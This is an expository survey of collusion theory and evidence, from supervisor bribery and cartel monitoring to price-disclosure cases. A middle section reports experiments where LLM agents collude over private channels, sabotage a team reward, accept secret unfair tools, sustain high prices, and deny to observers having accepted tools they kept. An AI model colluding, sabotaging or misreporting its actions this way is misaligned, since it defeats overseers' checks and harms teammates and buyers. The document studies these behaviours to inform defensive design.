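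In an early model by the economist Jean Tirole, a supervisor may find proof of an agent's true costs and take a bribe to hide it. Laffont's condition for preventing this is that the supervisor's reward for honesty must at least equal the amount at stake in the collusion divided by its transaction cost. If hiding the proof is worth 12 to the agent, who must spend 2 to give the supervisor a benefit worth 1, the reward must be at least 6. The designer can therefore raise the reward, lower the stakes or make collusion costlier. Reducing *s* in the pay example lowers the stakes, and restricting what agents know about each other makes collusion costlier.

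Tirole took the transaction cost as given. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) instead derives it from what the agents don't know about each other. Suppose agent A would gain 5 if agent B supported a false report to the designer. Supporting it costs B either 1 or 4, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If A knew B's cost, it could offer just enough for B to accept every time. Without that knowledge, A can offer 4, which B always accepts, for a gain of 1, or offer 1, which B accepts half the time, for an average gain of 2. A makes the low offer, so half the deals fail even though both agents could have gained from them. A designer who told A about B's cost would make the collusion succeed every time.

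A contract is collusion-proof if it leaves the agents no side deal worth making. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts. Intuitively, if a contract would lead the agents to some outcome through a side deal, the designer can write that outcome into the contract directly.

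Laffont and Martimort model a public good, such as a bridge that two towns would share. Each town privately knows what the bridge is worth to it. If the two values tend to be high or low together, the designer can check each town's report against the other's and penalise suspicious mismatches. When the towns can't collude, even a slight correlation is enough in theory for a fully efficient outcome. When they can collude, they can coordinate their reports, and Laffont and Martimort show that the best collusion-proof contract must give up some efficiency. Comparing reports, like comparing outputs, therefore works less well on agents that act together than on agents that act separately.

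The assumption that agents can enforce a secret and possibly illegal contract is strong. Laffont calls it a shortcut and says that a satisfactory account would need repeated dealings and reputation. The grim-trigger calculation is a simple version of that account, in which the threat of future punishment enforces the agreement in place of a court. Private information hampers that arrangement too, because agents must agree on who gives up what before they have anything to enforce.

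### Choosing what a supervisor knows

A designer might want to keep a supervisor ignorant to make collusion harder, but an ignorant supervisor is of little use. In *Collusion and delegation under information control*, Asseyer (2020) works out how much the supervisor should know. An agent can produce a good at a cost of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and only the agent knows the cost. The good is worth between 2 and 3 to the designer, say 2.7.

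Without a supervisor, the designer does best by offering a price of 1. The agent accepts a third of the time, and the designer's average gain is 0.57. With a supervisor who knows the cost and can't take bribes, the designer can pay exactly the cost whenever it is below 2.7, for an average gain of 0.8. But a fully informed supervisor who can collude will take a bribe to give the agent the highest price the designer allows, and the designer's average gain falls to 0.57 at best.

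Asseyer shows that the designer can still get the full 0.8 by telling the supervisor only whether the cost is 2. The supervisor then can't distinguish a cost of 1 from a cost of 3. The designer lets the supervisor choose the price, pays the supervisor 2 minus that price if the agent accepts, and charges the supervisor 1 if the agent refuses.

| Agent's cost | What the supervisor knows | Price offered | Supervisor gets | Designer gains |
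|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost is 1 or 3 | 1, accepted | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Cost is 2 | 2, accepted | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Cost is 1 or 3 | 1, refused | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.8 |

A bribe no longer helps because the designer pays the supervisor and agent a total of 2 for each good, whatever price the supervisor sets, so any increase in the agent's price comes out of the supervisor's share. The supervisor must be partly ignorant of the cost, because a supervisor who knew it was 3 would reject the contract rather than lose 1 for certain.

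The supervisor must also be able to bear that loss. In Asseyer's general model, a supervisor with nothing to lose does not help the designer at all. For an LLM agent that checks another agent's work, the equivalent loss would be a deduction from the score it tries to maximise.

Asseyer applies the split to public procurement, where a supplier's cost may depend on both the type of project and the supplier's specialisation. The buyer can show the procurement officer the project data and hide the supplier's past performance. Asseyer also describes a related idea from the economists Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang, who keep the agent uncertain about the monitor's pay instead. If the designer randomises that pay, the agent doesn't know how large a bribe the monitor would need. Randomising costs nothing for a designer who cares only about average payments.

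### Keeping the scoring rule secret

A designer can also hide the rule itself. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they didn't know which part the test would cover. They also describe how, when *U.S. News* published the weights behind its law school rankings, some schools cut their number of full-time students to raise median test scores or created jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures.

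Their model has a single agent, so it concerns gaming rather than collusion. The agent divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier for it. The designer wants balanced effort but doesn't know which task is easier. Under a published linear rule, the agent concentrates too heavily on the easier task. Under the opaque alternative, the designer commits to choosing at random between two rules, each of which gives more weight to a different task. An agent that dislikes risk then spreads its effort across both tasks to insure against either choice.

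That insurance motive also makes opacity expensive, because the agent bears more risk and wants compensation for it. Ederer and colleagues show that for any such random scheme, some published contract produces the same total effort at a lower risk cost. The published contract is better overall if the agent has no private information about which task is easier, if it hardly minds risk, or if the designer has little need for balance between tasks. Opacity is better when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it strongly dislikes risk and the designer can measure performance accurately.

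The point about risk carries over to two colluding agents. Suppose the designer tosses a coin after each round to choose between the relative-pay rule and the individual rule, which pays 6 plus own output. Joint slacking now earns each agent 8 on average, joint work 7 and working alone 9. Sustaining joint slacking takes a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the agents learned the result of the toss before each round, they could slack only when relative pay applied, and 0.4 would be enough. Secrecy therefore makes collusion harder here, but for agents that care only about average pay, a published rule that always subtracts half the other agent's output gives the same threshold of 0.5. A designer of LLM agents would therefore need to test whether they respond to risk at all before relying on secrecy.

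Opacity can also discourage the effort the designer wants. In the pay example, effort costs 3 and adds 4 to pay, so an agent will stop working if it thinks the chance that its output counts is below 75 percent. A cooperative agent loses even more, because it would have used the objective to choose the right task.

Agents may also infer a secret rule from their pay, and in the original example three rounds can be enough. Suppose the agents compare results and find that when both produced 4, each received 10, and that when only one produced 4, it received 14 and the other received 6. If pay is linear in the two outputs, only one rule fits those figures. Random noise or frequent changes to the rule would slow the agents down, but would make it harder for honest agents to learn what the designer values. The Q-learning algorithms described earlier reach high prices without any description of the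 market, so hiding a stable rule may only delay collusion in a system that runs for long enough.

### LLM agents with a stated objective and a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) tested LLM agents that were supposed to cooperate on scheduling hospital patients, dividing up software tasks or arranging meetings. Every agent's prompt contained the joint reward function, which scored the whole team's performance. In the software setting, for example, the team gained points for finishing more tasks and more urgent ones, and lost points for high costs and duplicated work.

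A known objective lets researchers measure the damage from collusion. Nakamura and colleagues calculated the best joint reward available and subtracted what the team achieved. They also calculated how far each agent fell short of the best it could have done for itself, given the others' choices. If two suspected colluders had smaller shortfalls than their teammates, the difference counted as a coalition advantage. Separately, another LLM read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

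In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel in addition to the public one. The prompts didn't encourage them to collude. Eleven of the nineteen models showed a larger coalition advantage than in runs without the private channel. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their own combined reward, fifteen models did.

Eleven out of nineteen is weak evidence, because any increase counted and chance would produce nine or ten. Across all the models, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The rating of the messages rose more reliably, by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The private channel therefore led to more talk that looked like collusion but did not reliably benefit the pair. In a follow-up with 50 runs, GPT-4.1 mini showed a significant advantage, but the researchers had chosen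 that model because its first results were high.

Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude in their messages but often choose actions that don't carry out the plan. With Kimi K2, even letting the colluders act first barely helped them, because they failed to take better options that were still open. Planning a joint deviation is a different skill from finding the actions that make it benefit the colluders, and a more capable model could do both.

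Some roles also gave a coalition more power. In the hospital, a coalition that included the agent in charge of supplies could reliably pursue its goal. When told to sabotage the joint reward even at its own expense, it raised the team's loss from 4–9 percent of the possible range to 16–30 percent. Coalitions of department agents had fewer ways to influence the outcome. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

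### Whether agents accept an unfair advantage

The agents in that experiment received their private channel without asking for it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, instead let an agent in four-player games choose whether to share a tool with one partner. The tool was either a private channel or a set of secret strategic hints. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

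Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then tried five other wordings of the same offer. The table gives the percentage of private-channel offers that each of four models accepted.

| Wording of the offer | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
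| Secret and unfair (baseline) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| Game designer not mentioned | 52 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Word "unfair" removed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ethical concerns raised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

Only the two wordings that raised ethical concerns reduced acceptance across most models. When the offer raised these concerns without mentioning penalties, the larger models accepted each tool 0 to 16 percent of the time. Three of the four smallest models still accepted 55 to 100 percent of the time, and this fell to 33 to 65 percent when the offer also warned of disqualification or lost points. But Mixtral, which refused the hints when the offer raised only ethical concerns, accepted them 52 percent of the time when the offer also mentioned penalties.

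The neutral wording reversed both models' refusals, and it is the more realistic test because someone offering a collusive tool has no reason to attach a warning. Four newer models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, also accepted the neutrally worded channel every time when the prompt didn't mention an observer. When told that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, the two GPT models still always accepted, Opus 5 accepted 82 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also refused every time when told that the evaluator could not inspect the decision. Most models accepted just as often when the offer didn't mention the game's designer, which suggests that they weren't accepting only because an offer from the designer could reasonably be treated as part of the game.

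In another test, Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but left the rules and scoring in the prompt. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, but it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, didn't change their answers. For most of the models, then, the rules and scoring were enough to produce the same answers without an instruction to pursue points.

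These agents also acted on their plans. In a bluffing card game played by four small open-weight models, partners used the channel to promise not to challenge each other's bluffs. Their challenge rate fell from 98 to 31 percent, and their average score per game rose from 10.3 to 31.8. A promise not to challenge a partner is easier to carry out than a better division of hospital work, which may be why these agents followed through more reliably than those in the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues.

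Asking agents what they have done is much less reliable than checking. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models to report whether they had accepted a tool. The models denied it in 72 of 456 cases, and in 65 of those 72 they had also chosen to keep the tool. Nearly all the denials came when agents were told in the prompt that an observer could see only their report, not the record of their decision.

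Neither study varied whether agents knew the objective. Nakamura and colleagues put the joint reward function in every prompt, and Zeng and Rudzicz always left the scoring visible. A direct test would independently vary whether agents know the full reward rule and whether they have a private channel, giving four conditions. In the relative-pay game, agents that know only that their own output raises their pay should work with or without a channel, until they infer the rest of the rule. If agents that know the full rule slack more, and the channel widens the gap, then telling them the rule has helped them collude. Running the same four conditions on a task where agents can't gain by colluding would show how much useful work the designer loses by withholding the rule.

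## Letting agents see what the others did

Grim trigger deters cheating only if the other agents notice the cheating, just as the fruit pickers held back only where they could see each other. So a designer who shows agents each other's past choices, perhaps to help them plan, may also help them police a cartel. But the same information can help an agent cheat, and several real cartels made an effort to hide their members' sales from one another.

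### Late or uncertain detection

In the two-seller market, each seller earns 18 a round when both sell 3. A seller who switches to 4.5 earns 20.25 until the rival notices, and 16 in every round after that. If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice, holding back is at least as good as cheating when

18/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.25(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + 16δᵏ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.53. The required discount factor is 0.53 if the rival notices after one round, 0.73 after two, 0.85 after four and 0.94 after ten.

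A delay can therefore break up a cartel of impatient agents, but it has less effect on patient ones. At δ = 0.95, collusion survives a delay of up to 12 rounds. The effect depends on how much value future profits lose over the whole delay. A firm that discounts profits at 10 percent a year would still collude even if its rival took six years to detect cheating. Publishing prices a month late is unlikely to stop such firms by itself.

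Detection can also be uncertain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* models a rival who notices cheating with probability ρ and otherwise keeps colluding. With the two sellers' profits, its formula gives a discount factor of 2.25/(2.25 + 2ρ) as the level required to sustain collusion. This is 0.53 when detection is certain, 0.69 when the chance of detection is 50 percent and 0.92 when it is 10 percent.

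The ρ in each seller's condition is the chance that the rival notices that seller cheating, so a cartel can fail even if one side sees everything. If seller A can see B's actions but B can't see A's, A can punish B for cheating, but nothing stops A from cheating.

### Price wars without cheating

In this market, a seller can detect cheating even when the rival's sales are hidden, because the price is 12 minus the total quantity. A seller who sells 3 at a price of 4.5 knows the rival sold 4.5. The seller can also work out the rival's profit, and feedback on rivals' profits can have effects of its own. A rival's choice stays hidden only if something else also affects the price.

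The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed that case in 1984. In their model, demand varies at random and sellers can't observe each other's output, so a low price may mean that someone cheated or only that demand was low.

Suppose demand in the two-seller market varies around its usual level, so that the profits above become averages. Both sellers treat a price below some trigger as a warning. The price falls that low with probability *a* when both sell 3, and with a higher probability *b* when one of them sells 4.5. If the sellers ignored low prices, cheating would go unpunished. If they responded by selling 4 forever, the cartel would end the first time weak demand pushed the price below the trigger. Green and Porter's solution is a price war of limited length, after which both sellers go back to selling 3.

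Cheating gains 2.25 at once but makes a price war more likely. A war in which both sell 4 for *T* rounds is enough to deter it if

δ(1 − δᵀ)(2*b* − 4.25*a*) ≥ 2.25(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.95, with *a* = 10 percent and *b* = 60 percent, the war must last at least four rounds. With a four-round war, restraint lasts ten rounds on average before each war, and each seller earns an average of 17.4 a round instead of 18. Neither seller cheats in this equilibrium, and both know that every low price was bad luck. They still go through with the war because selling 4 is the best reply to a rival who sells 4.

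Noise quickly reduces the profit from this arrangement. If *a* is 20 percent and *b* is 50 percent, the price war has to last 31 rounds, and average profit drops to 16.3, barely above the Nash profit of 16. If *a* is 25 percent and *b* is 50 percent, 2*b* − 4.25*a* is negative and no price war is long enough. A designer who can't completely hide past choices could therefore still disrupt this kind of cartel by blurring them. But a sudden fall in prices doesn't prove that collusion has ended, because such a cartel uses price wars to sustain itself.

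### When everyone sees the same signal

In 1992 Michihiro Kandori proved a general result that supports the view that better monitoring helps cartels. If all agents see the same signals and base their choices only on those signals, making the signals more precise can add to the outcomes they can sustain but never removes any. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain that this is because agents with a precise signal can always agree to act on a less precise version of it.

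For example, suppose the sellers have the better of the two price signals above, with low prices in 10 percent of honest rounds and 60 percent of dishonest ones. By drawing lots in public, they could ignore 26 percent of low prices and treat 14 percent of normal prices as low. They would then count prices as low in 20 percent of honest rounds and 50 percent of dishonest ones, the same rates as with the worse signal. So anything the sellers can sustain with the worse signal, they can also sustain with the better one.

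Natural experiments with published prices are a better guide to what agents will do than Kandori's result, which concerns what they could sustain. The result also relies on agents being able to ignore information together, but an agent can't be made to forget what it has privately learned about its rivals, and it may use that knowledge to cheat.

### Cartels that hid their own sales

Members of a European cartel in isostatic graphite passed a calculator around at their Italian meetings. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so everyone learned the total and could work out their own share but no one else's. The European copper plumbing tube cartel, which ran from 1988 to 2001, became more secretive as it became better organised. At first, its members compiled a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries. From 1998 they reported to a statistical bureau, which gave them only totals.

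These firms were already breaking the law, so a wish to comply with it can't easily explain the secrecy. Sugaya and Wolitzky offer another explanation. Information about rivals can help a cartel detect cheating and adjust its prices to market conditions, but it can also help a member choose the best time and place to cheat.

In their model, each firm has a home market that it can supply more cheaply than the others. The most profitable arrangement is for each to charge the monopoly price at home and stay out of the other markets. Demand in each market changes over time. If demand tends to persist from one round to the next, a rival's recent sales help a firm estimate what that rival's market is worth now.

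Suppose the number of units buyers want in a foreign market is either 3 minus the price or 4 minus the price, with equal probability. Demand has an 80 percent chance of staying the same in the next round. The local firm has no costs and charges 1.6 after weak demand and 1.9 after strong demand. An outsider could supply the market at a cost of 1 per unit.

If the outsider doesn't know which price to expect, it does best by charging just under 1.6, which always wins the market and earns 1.14 on average. If it knows how strong demand was, it can charge just under 1.6 or just under 1.9 accordingly, and earns 1.34. Seeing the other firm's past sales therefore makes cheating 17 percent more profitable, so the cartel's members must be more patient to sustain it.

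This holds only if the information has no offsetting benefit for the cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky's main conditions ensure that:

- Each firm always notices when an outsider enters its home market.
- Its own costs and past sales tell it all it needs to set the best price at home.
- The firms know each other's costs, so they can threaten a cheat with the harshest possible price war.

Under these conditions, plus a technical one about the signals, more precise information about rivals never makes the cartel easier to sustain. If every combination of demand, costs and signals is also possible, more precise information generally makes the cartel harder to sustain. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a version in which firms don't know each other's costs.

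The copper cartel seems to have met the first condition. Until at least 1995, tubes needed a separate certificate in each country, which made it easier to spot a foreign producer's sales.

If entry is harder to detect, information both helps and hurts the cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example with two firms in which one level of precision determines both how reliably firms detect entry and how much they know about foreign demand. To sustain the cartel, the firms must be just as patient with no information as with perfect information, but they can be less patient with anything in between. A designer who compromises by publishing blurred figures could therefore make collusion easier than it would be with full disclosure or none.

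That is the opposite of the advice from the noisy-price example, because the cartels work differently. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that another of their papers finds that full transparency helps a cartel most when firms repeatedly choose quantities in a shared market with linear demand, as the two sellers do. Their argument that privacy helps cartels applies to those that divide up markets. The LLM firms in *Institutional AI* that each left one product to the other resemble these cartels, so hiding their sales from each other wouldn't necessarily have helped buyers.

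Privacy can help a cartel even when demand never changes. Suppose firm 1 can keep firm 2 out of its market by charging a low price, but is so impatient that it will do this only if it can charge a high price in the next round. If firm 2 sees the low price, it knows a high one comes next and enters then. If an intermediary has firm 1 alternate between the two prices without telling firm 2 which rounds are which, firm 2 never sees better than even odds of a high price, so it stays out. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, so it doesn't show that such cases are common.

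The evidence from real cartels is thin. Three of four European cartels that relied heavily on sharing only totals also divided markets by territory or customer, as did ten of 20 others. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that none of their comparisons is statistically significant. Firms may also be more willing to report their sales if rivals can't see the figures. But at least one of the four, the plasterboard cartel, had outside experts audit its members' sales, so it didn't have to rely on them to report truthfully.

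### A secret winning bid

A bidding ring is a group of firms that agree in advance which of them will win a contract. Any other member can defect by undercutting the chosen winner. In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner study a ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori. They show that when defection is a concern, the chosen winner can do better by randomising its bid and keeping it secret from the other members, because a defector then risks losing the auction anyway.

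Suppose a town will pay at most 100 for a job that another ring member could do for 80. If the chosen winner tells the ring it will bid 100, that member can defect by bidding slightly less and gain almost 20. The winner could limit that gain to 10 by announcing a bid of 90. But if it secretly draws a bid between 90 and 100, with every value equally likely, a defector still can't expect to gain more than 10, and the winner's bid averages 95. Secrecy therefore earns the winner 5 more on average, at the town's expense.

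Learning the winner's bid before the auction helps members defect, while seeing the results afterwards helps them punish defectors. A record of past sales can do both, because it reveals earlier cheating and helps a firm plan its next move.

### LLM agents with and without rivals' prices

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient DeepSeek agents each saw up to 100 rounds of their own prices, sales and profits, and their rival's prices. They settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22 percent above the Nash price of 1.47. When the researchers removed the rival's prices from one agent's prompt, the average fell to 1.58, or 7 percent above Nash. Each version had ten runs.

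*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* describes in detail one run with unequal access. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices set its own at 1.60 early on and kept it there. The other agent considered a higher price, saw no sign that its rival would follow, and settled at 1.55 to take some of the rival's customers.

This fits the prediction that agents can't deter cheating they can't see. But the agent at 1.60 may have been cautious, since the pair had never reached the collusive price of 1.80. The stopping rule may also matter. The researchers ended a run once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, so a pair at 1.55 and 1.60 counted as settled even though one agent was undercutting the other.

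The researchers didn't run a version in which neither agent saw the other's prices, so their result shows the effect of unequal access, not of secrecy in general. When they repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, using five runs of each version, the average price again fell by 15 percentage points, from 57 to 42 percent above Nash. Both averages are higher than the price that maximizes joint profit, which is 31 percent above Nash, so successful policing of a profitable cartel can't fully explain them.

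*How language model agents reshape price competition* includes the missing version, using pairs of Gemini 3 Flash agents in a market with the same demand. In the starting design, each agent set a price every round. Its prompt used the wording that led to higher prices in the study by Fish and colleagues, and listed each of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices. The price index ended between 0.92 and 1.01 in the five runs, close to the joint-profit level of 1.

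The researchers then hid the rival's price from both agents, replaced the list with a summary, or did both. The summary had one line for each price the agent had charged, with its average sales, average profit and recent trend. It left out the order of events, so an agent couldn't easily see how its rival had responded to a particular price change. The researchers also counted the written plans in which agents discussed the rival's behaviour, such as its likely reactions or the risk of a price war.

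| What both agents saw | Price index | Plans that discuss the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Full list, rival's price shown | About 1 | 98% |
| Full list, rival's price hidden | Roughly half as high | 45% |
| Summary, rival's price shown | Roughly half as high | 82% |
| Summary, rival's price hidden | Lower still | 3–6% |

The percentages in the last row come from versions in which the agents also had to choose prices from a fixed menu. That restriction alone had little effect on prices, and asking agents for probabilities over the menu instead of a single price also had little effect.

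Hiding the rival's price therefore lowered prices, but the form of the history mattered about as much. Summaries roughly halved the index, even though agents could still see the rival's prices and still discussed its behaviour in most of their plans. Listing only the last five rounds in full did not lower prices, perhaps because five rounds are enough to show whether the rival answered a price cut with one of its own. The five runs of each version varied widely, so the halving is only a rough estimate.

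The index was lowest, at 0.13, when the researchers combined summaries and hidden rival prices with two other changes. Agents gave probabilities instead of single prices, and they made a decision only once every 50 rounds. In the original design, high prices made welfare 12.9 percent lower than it would have been at Nash prices. The combined changes reduced the loss to 0.8 percent. Because the researchers changed four things at once, the improvement can't be attributed to summaries alone.

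The study also used a second market, in which all buyers went to the cheapest seller and bought the same total amount at any price up to a ceiling. High prices there transfer money from buyers to sellers without reducing total welfare, so a designer who measured only total welfare would not notice them. Buyers kept 15 percent of the gains from trade when agents saw full lists with rival prices, and 95 percent when agents saw summaries without rival prices and made decisions every 25 or 50 rounds.

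Some kinds of agent don't collude even when they can see a rival's prices. In this second market, the researchers paired seven standard learning algorithms with each other and with copies of themselves for 10 million rounds. Each seller could see its rival's prices, yet 25 of the 28 pairings ended at competitive prices.

Three of the algorithms used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. Pairs of these algorithms reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that included none of them took a median of about 640,000 rounds. Seeing the rival's price helped these algorithms find profitable ways to undercut it. Their results are a benchmark for LLM agents in the second market, but not for the table's comparisons, which come from the first market.

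This kind of undercutting can also stop an LLM agent from keeping prices high. In one run, a competing algorithm that learned from the LLM agent's visible price stayed one or two price steps below it and took 71 percent of the two sellers' combined profits. After about 200 rounds, the LLM agent gave up its high price and both prices fell.

A second LLM agent was less disruptive. In a market with a cost of 0.10 and a price ceiling of 0.36, the researchers paired an agent that had a full list with one that had a summary. When each agent could see the other's prices, the one with the list stayed at the ceiling, while the other matched it or undercut it by one step. The market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 rounds.

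When the researchers hid the rival's price from the agent with the summary, the market price rose and fell in cycles and averaged 0.26, which is lower but still above the competitive range of 0.126 or less. The agent had learned from its own sales that buyers would still pay high prices. These were single runs, but they suggest that hiding rivals' prices may not be enough when an agent can roughly infer them from its own sales.

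## Publishing prices in real markets

The buyers in those simulated markets know every price, so only the sellers can learn anything from a published price list. Real buyers often don't know what the shop in the next street charges. When a regulator publishes prices, buyers can find the cheapest seller, and sellers can see when a rival has cut its price.

### What a price list does to buyers and sellers

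Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each buyer will pay up to 10 for one unit. One buyer in five compares prices and goes to the cheapest seller, while the others pick a seller at random. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) uses a model of this kind. Competing sellers vary their prices unpredictably, sometimes setting a high price to earn more from buyers who don't compare and sometimes a low one to win those who do. The average price paid is 10 times the share of buyers who don't compare, or 8 in this example. If a published price list raises the share who compare to two in five, the average falls to 6.

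The same list also helps sellers who want to keep the price at 10. A seller who undercuts slightly wins every buyer who compares prices, until the rival notices and both go back to competing. Collusion is stable if the weight sellers place on profits after that delay is at least ½. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, this weight is 0.28 if a price cut stays secret for a year and 0.73 if the list reveals it after three months. So the list could raise the average price to 10 instead of lowering it to 6.

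With *n* sellers, the weight must be at least 1 − 1/*n*. The three-month list would make collusion possible for three sellers, who need 0.67, but not for four, who need 0.75. The share of buyers who compare doesn't affect this condition, because more comparison raises both the gain from cheating and the loss from the price war that follows, and the two effects cancel out.

The opposing effects of publishing prices don't cancel in every market. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) models two petrol stations that differ in location and quality. Colluding stations can charge more when they detect each other's price cuts sooner, but they have to charge less as more drivers know the prices. If stations start using the published prices before drivers do, prices rise at first and fall later.

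### Danish concrete and Chilean petrol

Danish concrete firms used to publish list prices and then give customers confidential discounts, which averaged 25 to 31 percent. The Danish competition authority thought buyers would bargain harder if they knew about the discounts. In October 1993 it decided to publish what 18 plants actually charged for two grades of concrete. The reports gave each plant's average and lowest prices, with a delay of about three months.

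Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20 percent in less than a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 percent. The first report appeared on 8 April 1994. Between April and July, four plants around the city of Aarhus raised their lowest prices by 20 to 25 percent. Prices there had varied by up to 30 percent around the local average, but the variation narrowed to 2 to 4 percent as the largest discounts disappeared.

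Albaek and colleagues had no unaffected region to compare with, and the authority refused to give them its earlier price data. Construction was also recovering, and concrete output rose by almost 20 percent in 1994. But the plants had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987 they had used only about 41 percent of their capacity to produce over 50 percent more than in 1994. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell.

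The regional pattern also suggests that the reports raised prices. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the reports covered nearly all of the local market. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the reports covered half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. A national building recovery wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

The firms might have struggled to share these figures themselves because, as Albaek and colleagues point out, a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them to its trade association. The authority solved this problem for the firms by collecting prices from invoices. It stopped publishing in December 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

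Chile provides better evidence because its price website started at different times in different regions. From March 2012, petrol stations in the Santiago region had to post their prices online and update them within 15 minutes of a change. The rest of the country joined in stages by July. Luco compared stations in areas that had joined with those in areas that hadn't, using data from six cities between 2010 and 2013. Disclosure raised margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price and taxes) by about 9 percent on average.

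The change in margins varied widely between neighbourhoods, from a rise of around 12 percent in the poorest to a fall of 4 percent in the richest. Luco also had data from a smartphone app showing where people were when they looked up petrol prices. Margins rose with the number of searches in areas where few people searched, but fell as searches increased in areas where many did. Once the analysis included searches, income no longer had a statistically significant effect.

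This fits the model, although the link with searches is only a correlation. Stations in some areas may have charged less for reasons that also made drivers search more, and the app couldn't distinguish drivers from station managers checking on rivals. The main estimate is also limited because the stations in the data joined in only four groups, though Luco used statistical methods designed for so few groups.

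Drivers had little reason to use the website. Luco estimates that someone who filled a 50-litre tank every week would save $8 to $38 a year by going to the cheapest station nearby instead of a random one. The average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013 because of the higher margins. A station therefore had much more reason to watch the list than any one driver.

### German petrol and Israeli supermarkets

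Germany introduced a similar rule for petrol stations in September 2013, and prices fell. Stations had to report every price change immediately to a central database, which passed the figures to websites and apps. Montag and colleagues compared German stations with French ones, which had been under disclosure rules since 2007. Petrol prices fell by about 2.7 percent and diesel prices by about 1.8 percent relative to France. The effect was strongest in the first five months, then settled at 1 to 2 percent for both fuels. The initial fall in petrol prices was about 4 cents a litre, which is large given retail margins of around 10 cents.

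German stations had little to learn from the price database because the large oil companies already required their stations to check local rivals' prices several times a day. Drivers knew much less, so the rule mainly changed what they could see.

Montag and colleagues compared the two fuels to test how much drivers' prior knowledge mattered. Diesel drivers cover almost twice the distance of petrol drivers, so they have more to gain from finding low prices. Before the rule, diesel drivers reported 64 percent more prices per vehicle to an app that relied on its users for data. Stations sell both fuels, so the sellers and their knowledge of each other are the same for both. The larger fall in petrol prices therefore supports the view that disclosure helps most where buyers knew least before.

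App users reported the German prices from before the rule, and they may have been more likely to report low prices. If so, the true fall was larger than the estimate. Montag and colleagues got similar results when they used official national figures and compared Germany with 26 other EU countries.

Stations with no rival within five kilometres cut prices least, according to Montag's summary of the research, and prices fell further where local radio broadcast the cheapest offers. The published version of the study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), likewise concludes that disclosure works better with more sellers.

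In Israel, buyers benefited from published prices that most of them never looked up. From May 2015, supermarket chains had to post the price of every item in their stores online. Parliament had passed the law more than a year earlier, which gave Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, time to hire a survey firm to record prices in the stores before the rule took effect. They used four comparison groups:

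- the same products in the chains' online shops, where prices were already visible
- other products whose prices a consumer organisation already collected
- the same products in drugstores, which were exempt from the rule
- the same products in small grocery shops, which were also exempt

Prices fell by 4 to 5 percent relative to these groups, mainly at the more expensive chains. Consumers hardly used the new price-comparison websites, but the rule made it much cheaper for newspapers and broadcasters to survey the chains' prices, and discount chains cited these surveys in their advertisements. The four comparisons make it unlikely that some other change in food prices explains the fall, but they can't show how much of it came from advertising.

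### When one retailer loses the data

An Australian case changed what sellers knew but barely affected buyers. The country's five largest petrol retailers shared their prices through a company called Informed Sources, which updated them every 15 or 30 minutes, but drivers had no access. In 2014 the competition authority sued, alleging that a retailer could use the service to propose a price increase, see whether the others followed, and quickly withdraw it if they didn't. In a December 2015 settlement, one retailer, Coles, agreed to leave the service when its contract ended the following April.

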